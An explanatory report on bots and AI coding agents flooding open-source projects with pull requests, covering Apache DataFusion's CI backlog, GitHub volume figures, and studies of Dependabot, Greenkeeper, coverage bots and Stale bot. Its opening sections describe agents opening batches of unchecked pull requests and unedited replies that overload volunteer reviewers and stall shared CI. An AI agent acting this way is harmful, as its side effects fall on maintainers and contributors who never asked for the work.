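# When Automated Contributions Become Spam in Open-Source Projects, and How to Limit Them

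## How automated contributions reach a software project and who handles them

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Much of it is hosted on GitHub, Microsoft's hosting service, where each project has a repository containing its files and their full history. A few maintainers, often volunteers, decide what goes into a project's code, and everyone else has to propose changes to the maintainers. For years, programs called bots have proposed updates to outdated components, posted test results and sent reminders about inactive discussions. More recently, AI systems that write code have also begun to contribute, in numbers that have changed the daily work of maintaining a popular project.

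### One pull request, step by step

On 3 September 2026, a single account sent twelve proposed changes in under three hours to Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other data products build on. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the influx of such submissions from the reviewers' side. Lamb thinks AI agents wrote most of them from short prompts and that hardly anyone checked them first, which is a reasonable inference from how quickly they arrived.

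Each of the twelve was a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that someone with authority over the project must accept or decline. An outsider cannot write to the project's repository, so the work starts in a fork, the outsider's own copy. The agent edits the fork and then asks the maintainers to pull the difference into the original. GitHub shows that difference line by line, next to a discussion thread and a merge button. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, list five functions of pull requests. They group changes for testing and merging, let reviewers inspect them, keep the reasons for the decision, record who proposed and who approved, and give people without write access a way to contribute. Until the maintainers receive the request, the sender's side supplies nearly all the effort, which amounts to a prompt and some computing time.

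Opening the pull request starts to use other people's resources, because it triggers continuous integration (CI), in which machines build the project with the change and run the tests. DataFusion ran these jobs on capacity that the Apache Software Foundation shares among its projects. Jobs used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in autumn 2026 they waited more than seven hours, Lamb reports, which also delayed contributors who had nothing to do with the automated pull requests. The project then moved the tests into contributors' forks, where they count against each contributor's own allowance, and the time to run CI on the main repository fell back to minutes. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts GitHub's extra hardware for the wider surge in AI-written code at 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage.

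GitHub notifies everyone who subscribes to the repository's activity about each new pull request. Each notification takes only a glance, but if two hundred people subscribe, twelve pull requests generate 2,400 notifications before anybody has written a comment.

Then a maintainer reads the change and merges it, asks for revisions or closes it. This takes time even before the review starts, because somebody has to decide whether the change deserves one. *You can contribute if you* (2026) treats review time as an investment under uncertainty. The change may be worth having, the review may protect the project's design and direction, or an interested newcomer may grow into a regular contributor. Newcomers don't develop in this way if they answer review comments with unedited agent output, and such answers are one reason Lamb now closes pull requests.

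Maintainers also have work to do after a merge, because the project now owns the code and any bugs that came with it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, from February 2026, describes an imbalance in which the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer has to look after the code.

### The programs, and who invited them

A dependency bot opens a pull request or an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) when outside code that the project uses has a new version. The usual example is GitHub's Dependabot, which opened about 403,000 pull requests in one 30-day period, according to Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*.

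CI bots start builds and tests and report the results. Many projects use GitHub Actions for this, and its use has grown steeply. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI coding tools, quotes a GitHub executive's figures of 500 million minutes of machine time a week in 2023 and 2.1 billion minutes in one week of spring 2026.

Comment bots post messages such as test coverage reports, reviews or reminders in a project's discussions. CodeRabbit posts AI-written reviews on pull requests. Coding agents write code changes. Anthropic's Claude Code takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits the files, and can open the pull request and answer the reviewers, with or without a person checking.

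The burden on maintainers depends more on who asked for a program than on what type of program it is. Projects choose many of their bots. *The Present and Future of Bots in Software Engineering* (2022) cites a survey that found over 60% of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories used bots, mostly for simple tasks. A maintainer who installed a bot can change its settings or remove it. Nobody at DataFusion installed whatever produced the twelve pull requests, so the maintainers could only react to them.

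The same agent can be on either side of this line. Willison makes most changes to his own projects through pull requests that Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's agent, opens for him. There the person who gave the instruction also reads the result, and can stop asking when the reading gets tedious. When a stranger gives the instruction, that brake is gone. (An invitation doesn't cover everyone, though. Maintainers choose a comment bot, and then every contributor and subscriber gets its messages.)

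### What a project shares

Copying open-source code leaves all of it available to the next person, even after a million people have downloaded a project such as DataFusion. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes how the maintainer of SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, looked through other people's forks and found one where somebody had apparently set an autonomous agent to fix every open issue in the project. The fixes were not worth merging, but they made no work for the project because the fork's owner never submitted them.

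Submitting them would have used limited resources. A reviewer who spends an hour on one pull request can't spend that hour on others, and CI machines can run only so many jobs at once. Room in a discussion is limited too. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" after different people ran the same AI tools on the same code and reported the same bugs.

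The Torvalds remark comes from *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), which argues that open source faces a tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's phrase from 1968. Each herder on a shared pasture gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a small share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. On this account, reviewer capacity is the pasture. A contributor gains from every pull request sent, while the work of checking it is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone else. One team in the paper's material had six reviewers for thirty pull requests a day.

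The analogy is imperfect because Hardin's pasture was open to everyone, whereas maintainers can decline any pull request and cap how many an outsider keeps open, as DataFusion did. But someone still has to look at a pull request before declining it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) argues that projects that shut outsiders out also cut off their supply of future maintainers, so restrictions meant to protect maintainers' time may leave less of it overall. Baltes and colleagues put more hope in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that sustained a shared resource over the long term by setting and enforcing their own rules.

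### Noise, spam and side effects

Noise is bot activity that people find disturbs their communication or work. This depends on the recipient, so a message that helps a newcomer can be noise to a veteran. Bots that were invited can also create noise. *GitHub Marketplace for Practitioners and Researchers to Date* (2022) cites earlier research in which bots on pull requests could be disruptive and spam-like, until contributors ignored them.

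From here on, "spam" means repeated contributions that the recipients did not ask for and that take more effort to handle than they are worth, whatever the sender intended. A coverage report that everybody scrolls past is noise, but it isn't spam if the maintainers installed the tool that posts it, because the project asked for it. A single clumsy pull request from a stranger isn't spam either, but twelve in one night may be, depending on how useful they were and how much work it took to find out.

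A side effect is a change that an agent causes outside its task and that someone else has to deal with. The seven-hour CI queue is a side effect because it delayed everyone else's tests, when people had only asked their agents to fix bugs in DataFusion.

The clause about intention is there because almost everyone who has written about this influx believes the senders mean well. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, thinks people are mostly trying to help but are overwhelming maintainers in the process. Lamb gives the example of a prompt to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, which is not obviously malicious but still does serious damage.

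Well-meant contributions can become spam, mostly because each sender sees one contribution while the maintainer sees the whole queue. The tenth report of a kernel bug may be as accurate and well meant as the first, but it takes about as long to read and adds almost nothing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared. However, Baltes and colleagues note that accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, and that these were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

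Stenberg does not call those reports slop, since they identify real problems, and one could object more generally that "spam" is an unkind word for honest work. A contributor's intention does not change how many hours a maintainer spends reading, but it does matter for what the maintainer should do next, because a person who meant well can learn the project's customs and may be worth a patient reply.

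### How much arrives

GitHub publishes counts of both merged and opened pull requests, which are easy to confuse. Merged pull requests are changes that somebody accepted, while opened pull requests are proposals, including those that maintainers decline or never answer. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* puts the merged count at about 25 million a month in January 2023 and over 90 million in June 2026. Willison recorded that the figure on the screen at GitHub's conference in late October was already 220 million a month.

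Treude and Baltes relay a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents a month, which they date to June 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's annual report counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft, about six times the March number. That puts March at roughly 18 million, so the 17 million figure probably describes the spring, and the June date looks a little late. Dividing the 17 million opened by the 90 million merged gives neither the agents' share of the work nor their success rate, because the two figures count different things. Agents' share of all pull requests opened rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. The September share is a minimum because it covers only agents that GitHub could detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding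 agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

Most of those 110 million probably never reached a volunteer, because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where companies' own staff review the work. Amplifying, a site that tracks public GitHub activity, counted about 142,000 pull requests per weekday from six agents between May and October 2026, or some 4 million a month. Part of the gap may come from agents that leave no mark and so aren't counted. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million critical open-source repositories and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. So open source seems to have received fewer automated pull requests than GitHub's totals suggest, though the agents' share grew fivefold in seven months.

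The growth is hard to absorb because changes have become easy to write but not to review. The effort of writing a change also once showed commitment. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned DataFusion, its programming language and its procedures had earned a careful review. A pull request that took seconds to generate looks much the same in the queue but is no evidence of commitment.

Each change may even have become slower to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Rojas reports GitHub data in which 87% of agent-started pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

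*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) used the 2025 introduction of GitHub's Copilot reviewer as a natural experiment and found that, on balance, adopting it increased the burden. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, but projects that adopted the reviewer also received more pull requests. The rise in bot-written pull requests lasted, and these took longer to review and merge. Baltes and colleagues give a reason to expect this result. As long as a person must check any part of each contribution, total review time rises with the number of contributions, however good the tools get.

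Automated contributions are improving. de Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm now involve AI, and says that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. AI World likewise found that the rejected share fell as the agents' share rose. Each review is therefore more worthwhile than it was in 2025, but better contributions don't add reviewers. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and Lamb does not expect the number to stop climbing.

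## Assessing a dependency bot: updates gained and attention spent

Researchers have measured dependency bots since 2017, long enough to compare one generation of bots with the next. The bots help keep dependencies up to date, a chore that people often neglect. A typical project uses tens to thousands of packages of outside code, and each package keeps releasing new versions with bug fixes, security patches and sometimes a change that breaks the projects relying on it. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) cites a study of more than 4,600 GitHub projects, 81.5% of which still had outdated dependencies. Of the developers interviewed for that study, 69% hadn't known about the relevant security warning.

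A dependency bot watches for new versions of the packages a project uses and opens a pull request for each one, changing the version number in the project's list of dependencies. To judge whether this is worth the maintainers' time, most studies report the merge rate, the share of pull requests that maintainers accept. The merge rate is easy to calculate, but it misses updates that people make by hand after seeing the bot's request, and it counts pointless updates as successes if somebody merges them.

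### Greenkeeper and the two complaints

Greenkeeper was an early dependency bot for npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Mirhosseini and Parnin compared three groups of projects. Greenkeeper had sent pull requests to 2,578 of them. Another 3,619 displayed a badge, a small image on the project's page that turns red when dependencies are out of date, and 1,273 used neither tool. The Greenkeeper projects updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as the projects with neither tool, and averaged 85 days between updates instead of 114.

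Yet developers merged only 32% of the bot's pull requests that had an automatic test run, and 27% of those that did not. A project that accepts a third of a large number of proposals can still make more updates than it otherwise would.

Some of the extra updates didn't last. Projects using Greenkeeper went back to an older version 35% more often than projects with no tool, usually within two or three days, presumably because something had stopped working. Subtracting these reversals reduces the advantage from 1.6 to 1.5 times.

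Projects with the badge made 1.4 times as many updates as projects with no tool, a surprisingly large difference for an image that sends nobody a message. That difference was two thirds as large as the bot's. But Mirhosseini and Parnin warn that they found only correlations, and developers who care about updates may be the ones who install such tools. The projects with no tool were also less popular, with about half as many stars (GitHub's bookmarks) as the Greenkeeper group.

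They offer two explanations for the low merge rate. One is update suspicion, the expectation that a bot's change will break something, often because an earlier one did. Developers had some reason for it, as 24% of the builds triggered by Greenkeeper's pull requests failed. Passing tests don't fully remove the suspicion, because tests rarely cover everything. One developer found that a newer version of a mail-sending package no longer came with settings for services such as Gmail, and settled for an older release. After an experience like that, even a harmless update looks risky, and the reviewer has to be convinced to change working code.

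Notification fatigue occurs when people get so many messages from a bot that they ignore even the useful ones. Greenkeeper opened a separate pull request for each update, and package authors often publish several releases in a row. One popular package had a release to remove a forgotten debugging line and, minutes later, another to remove a stray comma. A burst like this could bring three to five pull requests to every project that used both the package and Greenkeeper.

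In the same study's survey, developers worried most about breaking changes, understanding what an update would do, and adapting their code. They worried least about checking for new versions, which was the part Greenkeeper automated. The bot therefore seems to have mostly saved people the easy part of the job, although the sample was small (55 developers, plus seven Greenkeeper users), and people who have never heard of a security warning are unlikely to list missing it among their worries.

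### When the warning is wrong

*There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) examined 93,196 issue reports that Greenkeeper, which closed in June 2020, opened in 9,632 projects over four years. Unlike the bot's pull requests, these reports warned about new releases that a project was already set to accept. An npm project can accept a range of versions of a dependency, such as every 1.x release from 1.0.0 onwards, and new installations then pick up new releases automatically. When a release inside the range appeared, Greenkeeper tested it and opened an issue if the tests failed. Such a warning can matter a lot, because a release that really is broken may stop new users from installing the project at all.

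In a typical project, about half of the issues came from Greenkeeper, counting from its first report there. For projects with at least the median number of issues, the typical share was 41.7%. Pooling every issue in the dataset gives only 14%, partly because big projects have many other issues and partly because the pool includes issues from before the bot arrived. Relative to other activity, the burden was therefore heaviest on small projects.

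Developers commented on only 9.3% of Greenkeeper's reports, compared with 74.6% of other issues in the same projects. The bot wrote 96.8% of the comments on its own reports, because it posted again whenever the package had another release. Developers closed its reports about as often as other issues, in a median of six days for popular packages, so they weren't ignoring all of them. But 99% of the reports still open showed no sign that a developer had ever reacted.

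Developers called the report a false alarm in 19.8% of their comments, meaning that the tests had failed for some reason other than the new release. This probably understates the problem, because most reports drew no comment. A better estimate comes from the bot's suggested remedy, which was to pin the dependency to its previous version. Greenkeeper tried this automatically and reported the result. If the new release had caused the failure, the tests should have passed again after pinning, but they did so only 32% of the time.

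About 55% of all the reports, 51,720 in total, were failed attempts. Rombaut and colleagues read the build logs for 381 of these and found that most of the problems were unrelated to the new release, such as style errors in the project's own code, missing files, or a version of Node (the program that runs the JavaScript) that another package did not support. In 10.8% of the sample, the project's lockfile, which records the exact versions installed, no longer matched its list of dependencies. Early versions of Greenkeeper changed the list without updating the lockfile, so the bot caused some of the failures it reported.

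The bot seems to have misidentified the cause in roughly half of its reports. Developers who did have a dependency problem to fix rarely took its advice to pin the old version. Of the dependency version edits they made in response to its reports, 88.8% moved to a newer version and only 7.8% pinned the old one.

### Security updates, and updates nobody needed

Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019, also opens pull requests that replace a version with a known vulnerability. Developers who are tired of bots should be least likely to ignore these security fixes. Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), found that JavaScript projects merged 65.42% of 13,003 such requests, twice Greenkeeper's rate, and typically did so within a day. However, they left out requests that were still open, which are the ones developers are most likely to have ignored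 out of fatigue. Counting them as unmerged lowers the rate to 56%.

Newer Dependabot requests had replaced 50.8% of the unmerged ones, and developers had already made the same update by hand in another 30.1% of cases. Failing tests accounted for just 3.2%. If the manual updates are counted along with the merged requests, projects adopted about three quarters of the fixes, and some of the replaced requests presumably led to a later merge. The merge rate therefore understates how often projects got the fix. It also leaves out the demand on developers' attention, because every replaced request had already sent its notifications.

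A merged update is worthless if the project never uses the updated package. Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry (2021), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies*, looked for packages that a project lists and ships but never uses. In the 143 Java projects where Dependabot was active, developers had accepted 3,168 of its updates, and 716 of these (22.6%) were to unused packages. Any time spent reviewing those updates was wasted, and removing the packages would have ended the requests. Removal is usually safe, as 89.2% of the directly listed packages that fell out of use stayed unused.

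Developers also made 22.0% of their own updates to unused packages, so it would be unfair to blame the bot alone. The detection tool misses some ways in which Java code can use a package, and it wrongly flags some packages as unused, including a popular one that is used only while the program is being built. The true share is therefore probably somewhat lower than 22.6%. The finding still shows that people accept a bot's updates without asking whether the project needs the package, so a high merge rate can come from inattention as well as satisfaction.

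### Dependabot's record in 1,823 projects

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest assessment. It covers 1,823 projects and 502,752 regular Dependabot pull requests (those without a security fix), and includes a survey of 131 developers. The median project had received 204 pull requests from the bot. The five packages with the most requests were all development tools, such as code-style checkers, which don't run in the finished product.

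He and colleagues measured the benefit by technical lag, the number of days between the release of the version in use and the release of the latest version, averaged over a project's direct dependencies. An up-to-date dependency counts as zero, so a project with one current dependency and one that is 60 days behind has a lag of 30 days. In the 613 npm projects they could analyse, the average lag fell from 48.99 days on the day of adoption to 25.38 days three months later. The share of projects with no lag rose from 25.9% to 35.7%.

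The average lag was already falling before adoption. It was 73.68 days ninety days earlier, so it had fallen by about as much before adoption as it would afterwards. Perhaps teams that decide to get their dependencies in order start by hand and then install a bot. To separate the bot's effect from this earlier trend, He and colleagues tried a regression that tests for a sudden break at the adoption date. They estimated a break of about 31 days in the lag, which is unlikely to be chance. But they did not account for differences between projects or types of dependency, and they say this leaves no firm answer. Dependabot probably did help, but it is hard to say how much.

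Projects merged about 70% of the regular requests, half of them within roughly four hours. They merged 74 to 76% of the security requests, but these took longer on average, even though most respondents said they prioritized them. Other tools merged 8.17% of the requests automatically, without anyone reviewing them. GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, arguing that a malicious release could then spread without any maintainer looking at it.

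Dependabot tried to address developers' suspicion of updates with a compatibility score, the percentage of other projects' test runs that passed after the same update. Developers seemed to heed the score when there was one, merging only 30.2% of requests that scored below 80%. But only 3.4% of requests had a score, because few pairs of versions had enough test runs, so most developers had to rely on their own tests.

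The evidence of fatigue comes from how projects configured Dependabot. Of the 1,823 projects, 42.57% changed at least one of the settings studied, which control how often the bot checks for updates, how many requests it may keep open, and which packages it covers. Projects tended to let it run freely in the first months. Among changes to the open-request limit made more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. 206 projects, or 11.3%, stopped using Dependabot.

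### How far the complaints go

Several of these figures are weaker evidence that the bot wears people out than they seem. The 62.5% is a share of the changes made by the minority of projects that adjusted the limit late, and the other 37.5% of those changes raised it. In the configurations in force at the time of the study, 35.8% had a limit above the default of five and only 2.3% had one below it. More than half had the bot check for updates daily. Most projects were therefore letting the bot send as much as before or more.

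The departures are even harder to interpret, because only 27 of the 206 projects that left Dependabot gave reasons. Nine named notification fatigue, seven complained that Dependabot couldn't group several updates into one pull request, and seven had trouble with its support for their package manager, with some projects giving more than one reason. Also, 26 of the departures came in a single month from one organisation, GitHub's own Octokit, so the 206 were not all separate decisions. Most of the projects that left still wanted a bot, since 68.4% moved to other automation, mostly to Renovate, a rival with more settings.

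The survey supports the milder reading. More respondents disagreed (47%) than agreed (31%) that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle. Over 90% agreed that it kept their dependencies up to date. About half said they had configured it to be less noisy, which may be why many of them could cope.

On the other hand, the sample leans towards satisfied users. Projects needed at least ten merged Dependabot requests, at least ten stars and regular activity to be included. A team that switched the bot off after two bad weeks, or let 50 requests pile up and merged four, would not appear. These criteria raise the merge rate and lower the share of projects that gave up the bot, so that share, 11.3%, is better read as a minimum for all projects that try it. In addition, only about one in ten of the people invited to the survey answered.

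The evidence suggests that most active projects that keep using a dependency bot find it worthwhile, though about a third of their developers feel overloaded by it. Nobody seems to have measured the projects where the bot failed early. Complaints are usually about how the bot delivers updates, and much less often about having updates at all.

### What has changed since

Dependabot's merge rate has hardly changed. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers Galaxy, a data-analysis platform, and *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers nf-core, a collection of analysis pipelines.

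| Who opened the pull request | Merged in Galaxy | Merged in nf-core |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.74% | 96.93% |
| Dependabot | 68.61% | 72.13% |
| Renovate | no separate figure | 98.46% |
| Other bots | 63.72% | 51.94% |

In nf-core, Renovate's pull requests did better than people's, so maintainers there don't reject updates just because a bot sent them. This doesn't prove that Renovate is the better bot, because the two bots may update different packages in different repositories, and a project can set Renovate to merge its own requests.

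Merge rates may also be becoming a poorer measure of whether projects adopt security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) started from 1,677 commits in which Java projects adopted a security fix, and 41.7% of them had no linked pull request or issue. In a sample of those that did, a bot had opened the request or issue about 40% of the time, which would mean that bots initiated roughly a fifth of all the fixes. Projects adopted bot-opened fixes after 9 days, compared with 89 days for those that developers opened. Bots may account for part of that gap, but projects that adopt fixes quickly may also be more likely to use bots. A study that looks only at bot requests will make projects seem faster than they are.

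The bots have changed in ways that address the complaints. Respondents to He and colleagues' survey asked for grouped updates more than any other feature, and GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (July 2026) recommends grouped monthly updates instead of daily ones. Dependabot also now waits three days after a release before proposing a routine update, but still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait should absorb bursts like the one with the stray comma, although projects that adopted a delay early did so mainly for security, not to reduce noise. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that security concerns motivated 83 of the 92 adoptions with a known motive.

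### Signs that the bot has become a burden

Counting the requests that no person reacted to, excluding those that merge automatically, is more useful than looking at the merge rate, which may be low because the bot closes its own outdated requests. In He and colleagues' sample, people reacted to 72.2% of requests, usually within a day. Those projects were active and had kept merging requests, so if a project's rate is well below this or keeps falling, its maintainers have probably stopped reading the requests. If newer requests regularly replace older ones before anyone has looked at them, the bot is sending updates faster than maintainers can decide on them.

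A project should count security requests separately, because fatigue is most harmful when an urgent fix goes unread among routine ones. It should worry if security requests have started to wait as long as updates to a code-style checker. A few long delays can be hard to see in the average wait, so it helps to look at the oldest requests too.

When a bot's request fails its tests, maintainers can run the same tests on the project's main branch, the current version without the update. If those fail too, the update probably didn't cause the failure. A project where this happens most of the time is in the same position as Greenkeeper's users, and will benefit more from repairing its tests than from changing the bot's settings.

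A high merge rate can also be a warning. If maintainers approve updates within seconds and reverse some of them days later, they are no longer reviewing, and the project is in effect merging automatically without having decided to. Regularly accepting updates to packages that the project doesn't use is another warning sign.

The last sign is that people do the work themselves. Some of He and colleagues' respondents ran all their updates at once from the command line and left Dependabot to close its own requests. For them the bot had become an inefficient notification service, since each notice came as a pull request with its own test run. One of them wanted a single panel listing everything out of date, similar to the badge of 2017.

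## Assessing CI bots and comment bots: machine time, messages and interruptions

Every pull request from a dependency bot starts CI, so each update uses machine time as well as somebody's attention. Machine time is easier to measure because CI services log how long each build takes. How disruptive a message is depends on who reads it and what it interrupted.

### Builds for packages that nobody uses

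Updating a package that a project lists but never uses can't change how the project's code behaves, so there is nothing to test. CI usually runs anyway because the list of dependencies has changed. In *Dependency-Induced Waste in Continuous Integration*, Weeraddana, Alfadel and McIntosh (2024) measured how much build time npm projects lose this way. They collected 20,743 commits (recorded changes to a project's files) from 1,487 projects between 2020 and 2022. Each commit changed only version numbers in the dependency list. They ran DepCheck, a tool that looks for listed packages that the code never refers to, and added up the build time of the commits that updated such packages.

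Builds started by dependency updates took 6,133 hours, of which 3,427 (55.88%) were wasted. These updates made up only about 3% of all commits in the projects, so the wasted share of overall CI time was much smaller. The median project wasted 24 minutes. A few wasted far more, including x-terminal, which spent 127 hours on unused packages.

Bot updates caused 92.93% of the wasted time. Dependabot accounted for 2,373 hours, or 69% of the total (the 74.52% in the paper's abstract is its share of the hours due to bots). These figures don't show that bots are more wasteful than people, because bots may also make most of the updates to used packages. In Java projects, Soto-Valero and colleagues found that people's updates went to unused packages almost as often as Dependabot's did.

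The 55.88% figure is also open to question. Weeraddana (2025) describes the study at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Tacit Inefficiencies and Barriers in Continuous Integration*, and considers the objection that a failed build is useful because it alerts developers to a problem. Counting only successful builds as waste lowers the share to 38.19%.

DepCheck can also be wrong, since it reads the code without running it. ESLint and Prettier, which check code style, and Jest and Mocha, which run tests, were among the "unused" packages that took the most build time. A project can use such tools without mentioning them in its own code, and a new version of a test runner can make a build fail. If DepCheck was wrong about these four every time, the share would drop to about 41%. The total hours are probably too low, though, because CI records survived for only a fifth of the commits that updated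 unused packages.

Weeraddana and her co-authors also built a tool that skips a build if the commit only updates an unused package and the previous build passed. It would have saved 68% of the wasted hours, and 94% of the builds it skipped would have passed. The failures they examined closely had causes such as network limits and cancelled runs, so skipping those builds would have done little harm.

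For a typical project, 24 minutes of builds over three years is negligible, and nobody has to read the result of a build that passes. Machine time becomes a problem for people when they have to wait for it, as they did in the CI queues at Apache DataFusion, or when a build hits its time limit and stops without a result. In 24 projects that Weeraddana chose because their builds often timed out, developers typically waited 24 hours after a timeout for a build that either passed or failed.

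### How a message becomes noise

A comment, unlike a passing build, goes to everyone who follows the discussion. For *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of bots on pull requests. Eighteen maintained projects, and six of those had also built bots. Together, the interviewees had dealt with 24 different bots. They described 25 kinds of problem. The most common was noise, which 12 people mentioned. The researchers used the interviews to develop a theory of the causes and effects of noise.

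Some of the causes are design choices. One coverage bot, for example, posts a comment by default, although it could show the same result as a small status mark. Other causes are accidents. Stale bot, which warns about inactive pull requests and then closes them, posts all the comments it missed at once when it recovers from an outage. Installing it can also set off a burst of comments, because it comments on every pull request that is already inactive. Bot developers also lack good test environments, so they sometimes test new versions on live projects.

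These causes lead to annoying behaviour. The most frequent complaint, from eight people, was about how often and when bots act. One maintainer gave the example of a bot that welcomes newcomers. If its greeting appears a second or two after the contributor submits a change, the contributor is still on the page and gets no notification. If it comes three minutes later, the contributor gets a notification, assumes a person has a question, and goes back to find an automatic greeting.

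Five people complained that bots were verbose, posting dense reports and large graphics in the middle of a discussion where a link would have been enough. Four complained that bots did tasks nobody had asked for. In one case, a faulty release process made a bot open a batch of pull requests, some by mistake, and an engineer had to apologise.

Whether people find any of this noisy depends on how experienced they are and what their project is used to. A veteran may mind a long coverage report more than a newcomer does, but one maintainer worried that newcomers would find even one or two bot comments noisy because the comments were so large.

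Eight interviewees said that having several bots made the annoyance worse. One described a repository with 30 bots, each posting whenever it finished its task. Any one of those messages might be reasonable, and each bot's developer probably pictured it as the only bot in the discussion, but a human reply is easy to miss among 30 bot comments. Because the bots finish at different times, their messages also arrive as separate interruptions. Later researchers proposed a mediator bot to gather such messages in one place.

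In the last steps of the theory, noise produces information overload, which disrupts both conversation and work. Some people missed important comments from colleagues. Others stopped work to check whether a notification came from a person or a bot, and one said it took five minutes to establish that a message was spam. Even a former maintainer of one project began to receive review requests after the project installed a bot that suggests reviewers.

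People responded by switching comments off, making the bot act less often, or unwatching the repository. Unwatching helps only the person who does it, and they also lose useful notifications.

To check the theory, Wessel and colleagues sent it to all 21 interviewees. Ten replied, agreed that it was accurate and suggested small changes, such as adding the redesign of a bot to the list of remedies. This is good evidence that the researchers understood those ten people, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because they had recruited partly among people who had posted about bots and in projects that used at least three of them. The theory does help in finding the right fix for a noisy bot. Shortening its comments won't help if people mind the timing, and changing the length or timing won't help much if 29 other bots are still posting.

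### What changed after projects installed a coverage bot

*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) compared pull requests before and after 1,194 projects installed a code review bot. Unlike interviews, this comparison can show whether bots change how much people talk to each other or how many contributions they accept. Nearly all the projects used Coveralls or Codecov, which comment on each pull request with the share of the code that the tests run (test coverage) and point out changed lines that no test reaches.

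The researchers took twelve months on either side of the installation, leaving out the 30 days around it, and fitted a model of this form to each monthly measure:

log(measure) = a + b × month + c × installed + d × months since installation + controls

*Installed* is 0 before the project adopts the bot and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the monthly trend. The controls include project size and the number of pull requests received. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the bot.

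Merged pull requests jumped by about 10% (c = 0.095), and those closed without merging fell by about 15%. Both had already been moving in these directions, and both trends sped up slightly. Because the model controls for how many pull requests came in, this means projects accepted a larger share of them.

The median time to merge a pull request also rose by about 29% when the bot was introduced and did not come back down, presumably because contributors had to write the missing tests first. Rejections gradually became faster. Maintainers said in follow-up interviews that they no longer spent time on requests that failed their tests and lowered coverage. If that is typical, the bot moved some work from maintainers to contributors, which is often what a project wants.

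The study is often cited for finding that people comment less after a bot arrives. The changes it measured are statistically significant but far too small for anyone to notice from one month to the next. On merged pull requests, the median number of human comments first rose by about 2% (c = 0.023) and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend (d = −0.002). After twelve months the fall had just about cancelled the rise. On unmerged requests, comments dropped by about 2.5% at once, with no further change in the trend.

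This may explain why developers' impressions don't match the measurements. Wessel et al. (2020) surveyed 127 maintainers who had adopted code review bots, and many had not noticed a fall in human comments. They reported more noise, more time spent on tests, and newcomers who gave up. They also felt the bots had reduced their workload, which was one of their reasons for installing them.

The twelve people interviewed for *Quality Gatekeepers* were much more likely to report noticing a change. Eight had seen less communication in their own projects, six had seen fewer and faster rejections, and five had seen more merges. But the interviewer had told them the results first and asked them to suggest reasons, so they may have been looking for examples that fitted.

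Some of the interviewees' examples are specific enough to believe. One remembered a maintainer who had to keep telling contributors that their tests were missing, until a bot took over. Removing such comments is a clear gain, and it could easily happen without much change in a project's total number of comments. Less positively, one person thought developers asked fewer questions because they trusted the bots too much. Another said people paid less attention to the bots because their messages were repetitive.

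The sample probably makes the bots look better than they are, because Wessel and colleagues left out projects that had tried a bot briefly or switched it off during the period. Those projects are the most likely to have found it annoying. Results also varied between projects. In a pilot study of two projects, human comments increased in one, the web framework CakePHP, after it adopted Codecov.

### Stale bot: a shorter queue and fewer contributors

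Unlike coverage bots, which respond to new contributions, Stale bot responds to inactivity. After a set number of days without activity, it labels a pull request as stale and posts a warning, then closes the request if nobody reacts within a further period. GitHub released it in 2017 to help with backlogs, which can become unmanageable. In 2016, DefinitelyTyped, a large collection of type definitions for JavaScript packages, had declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request more than about a month old.

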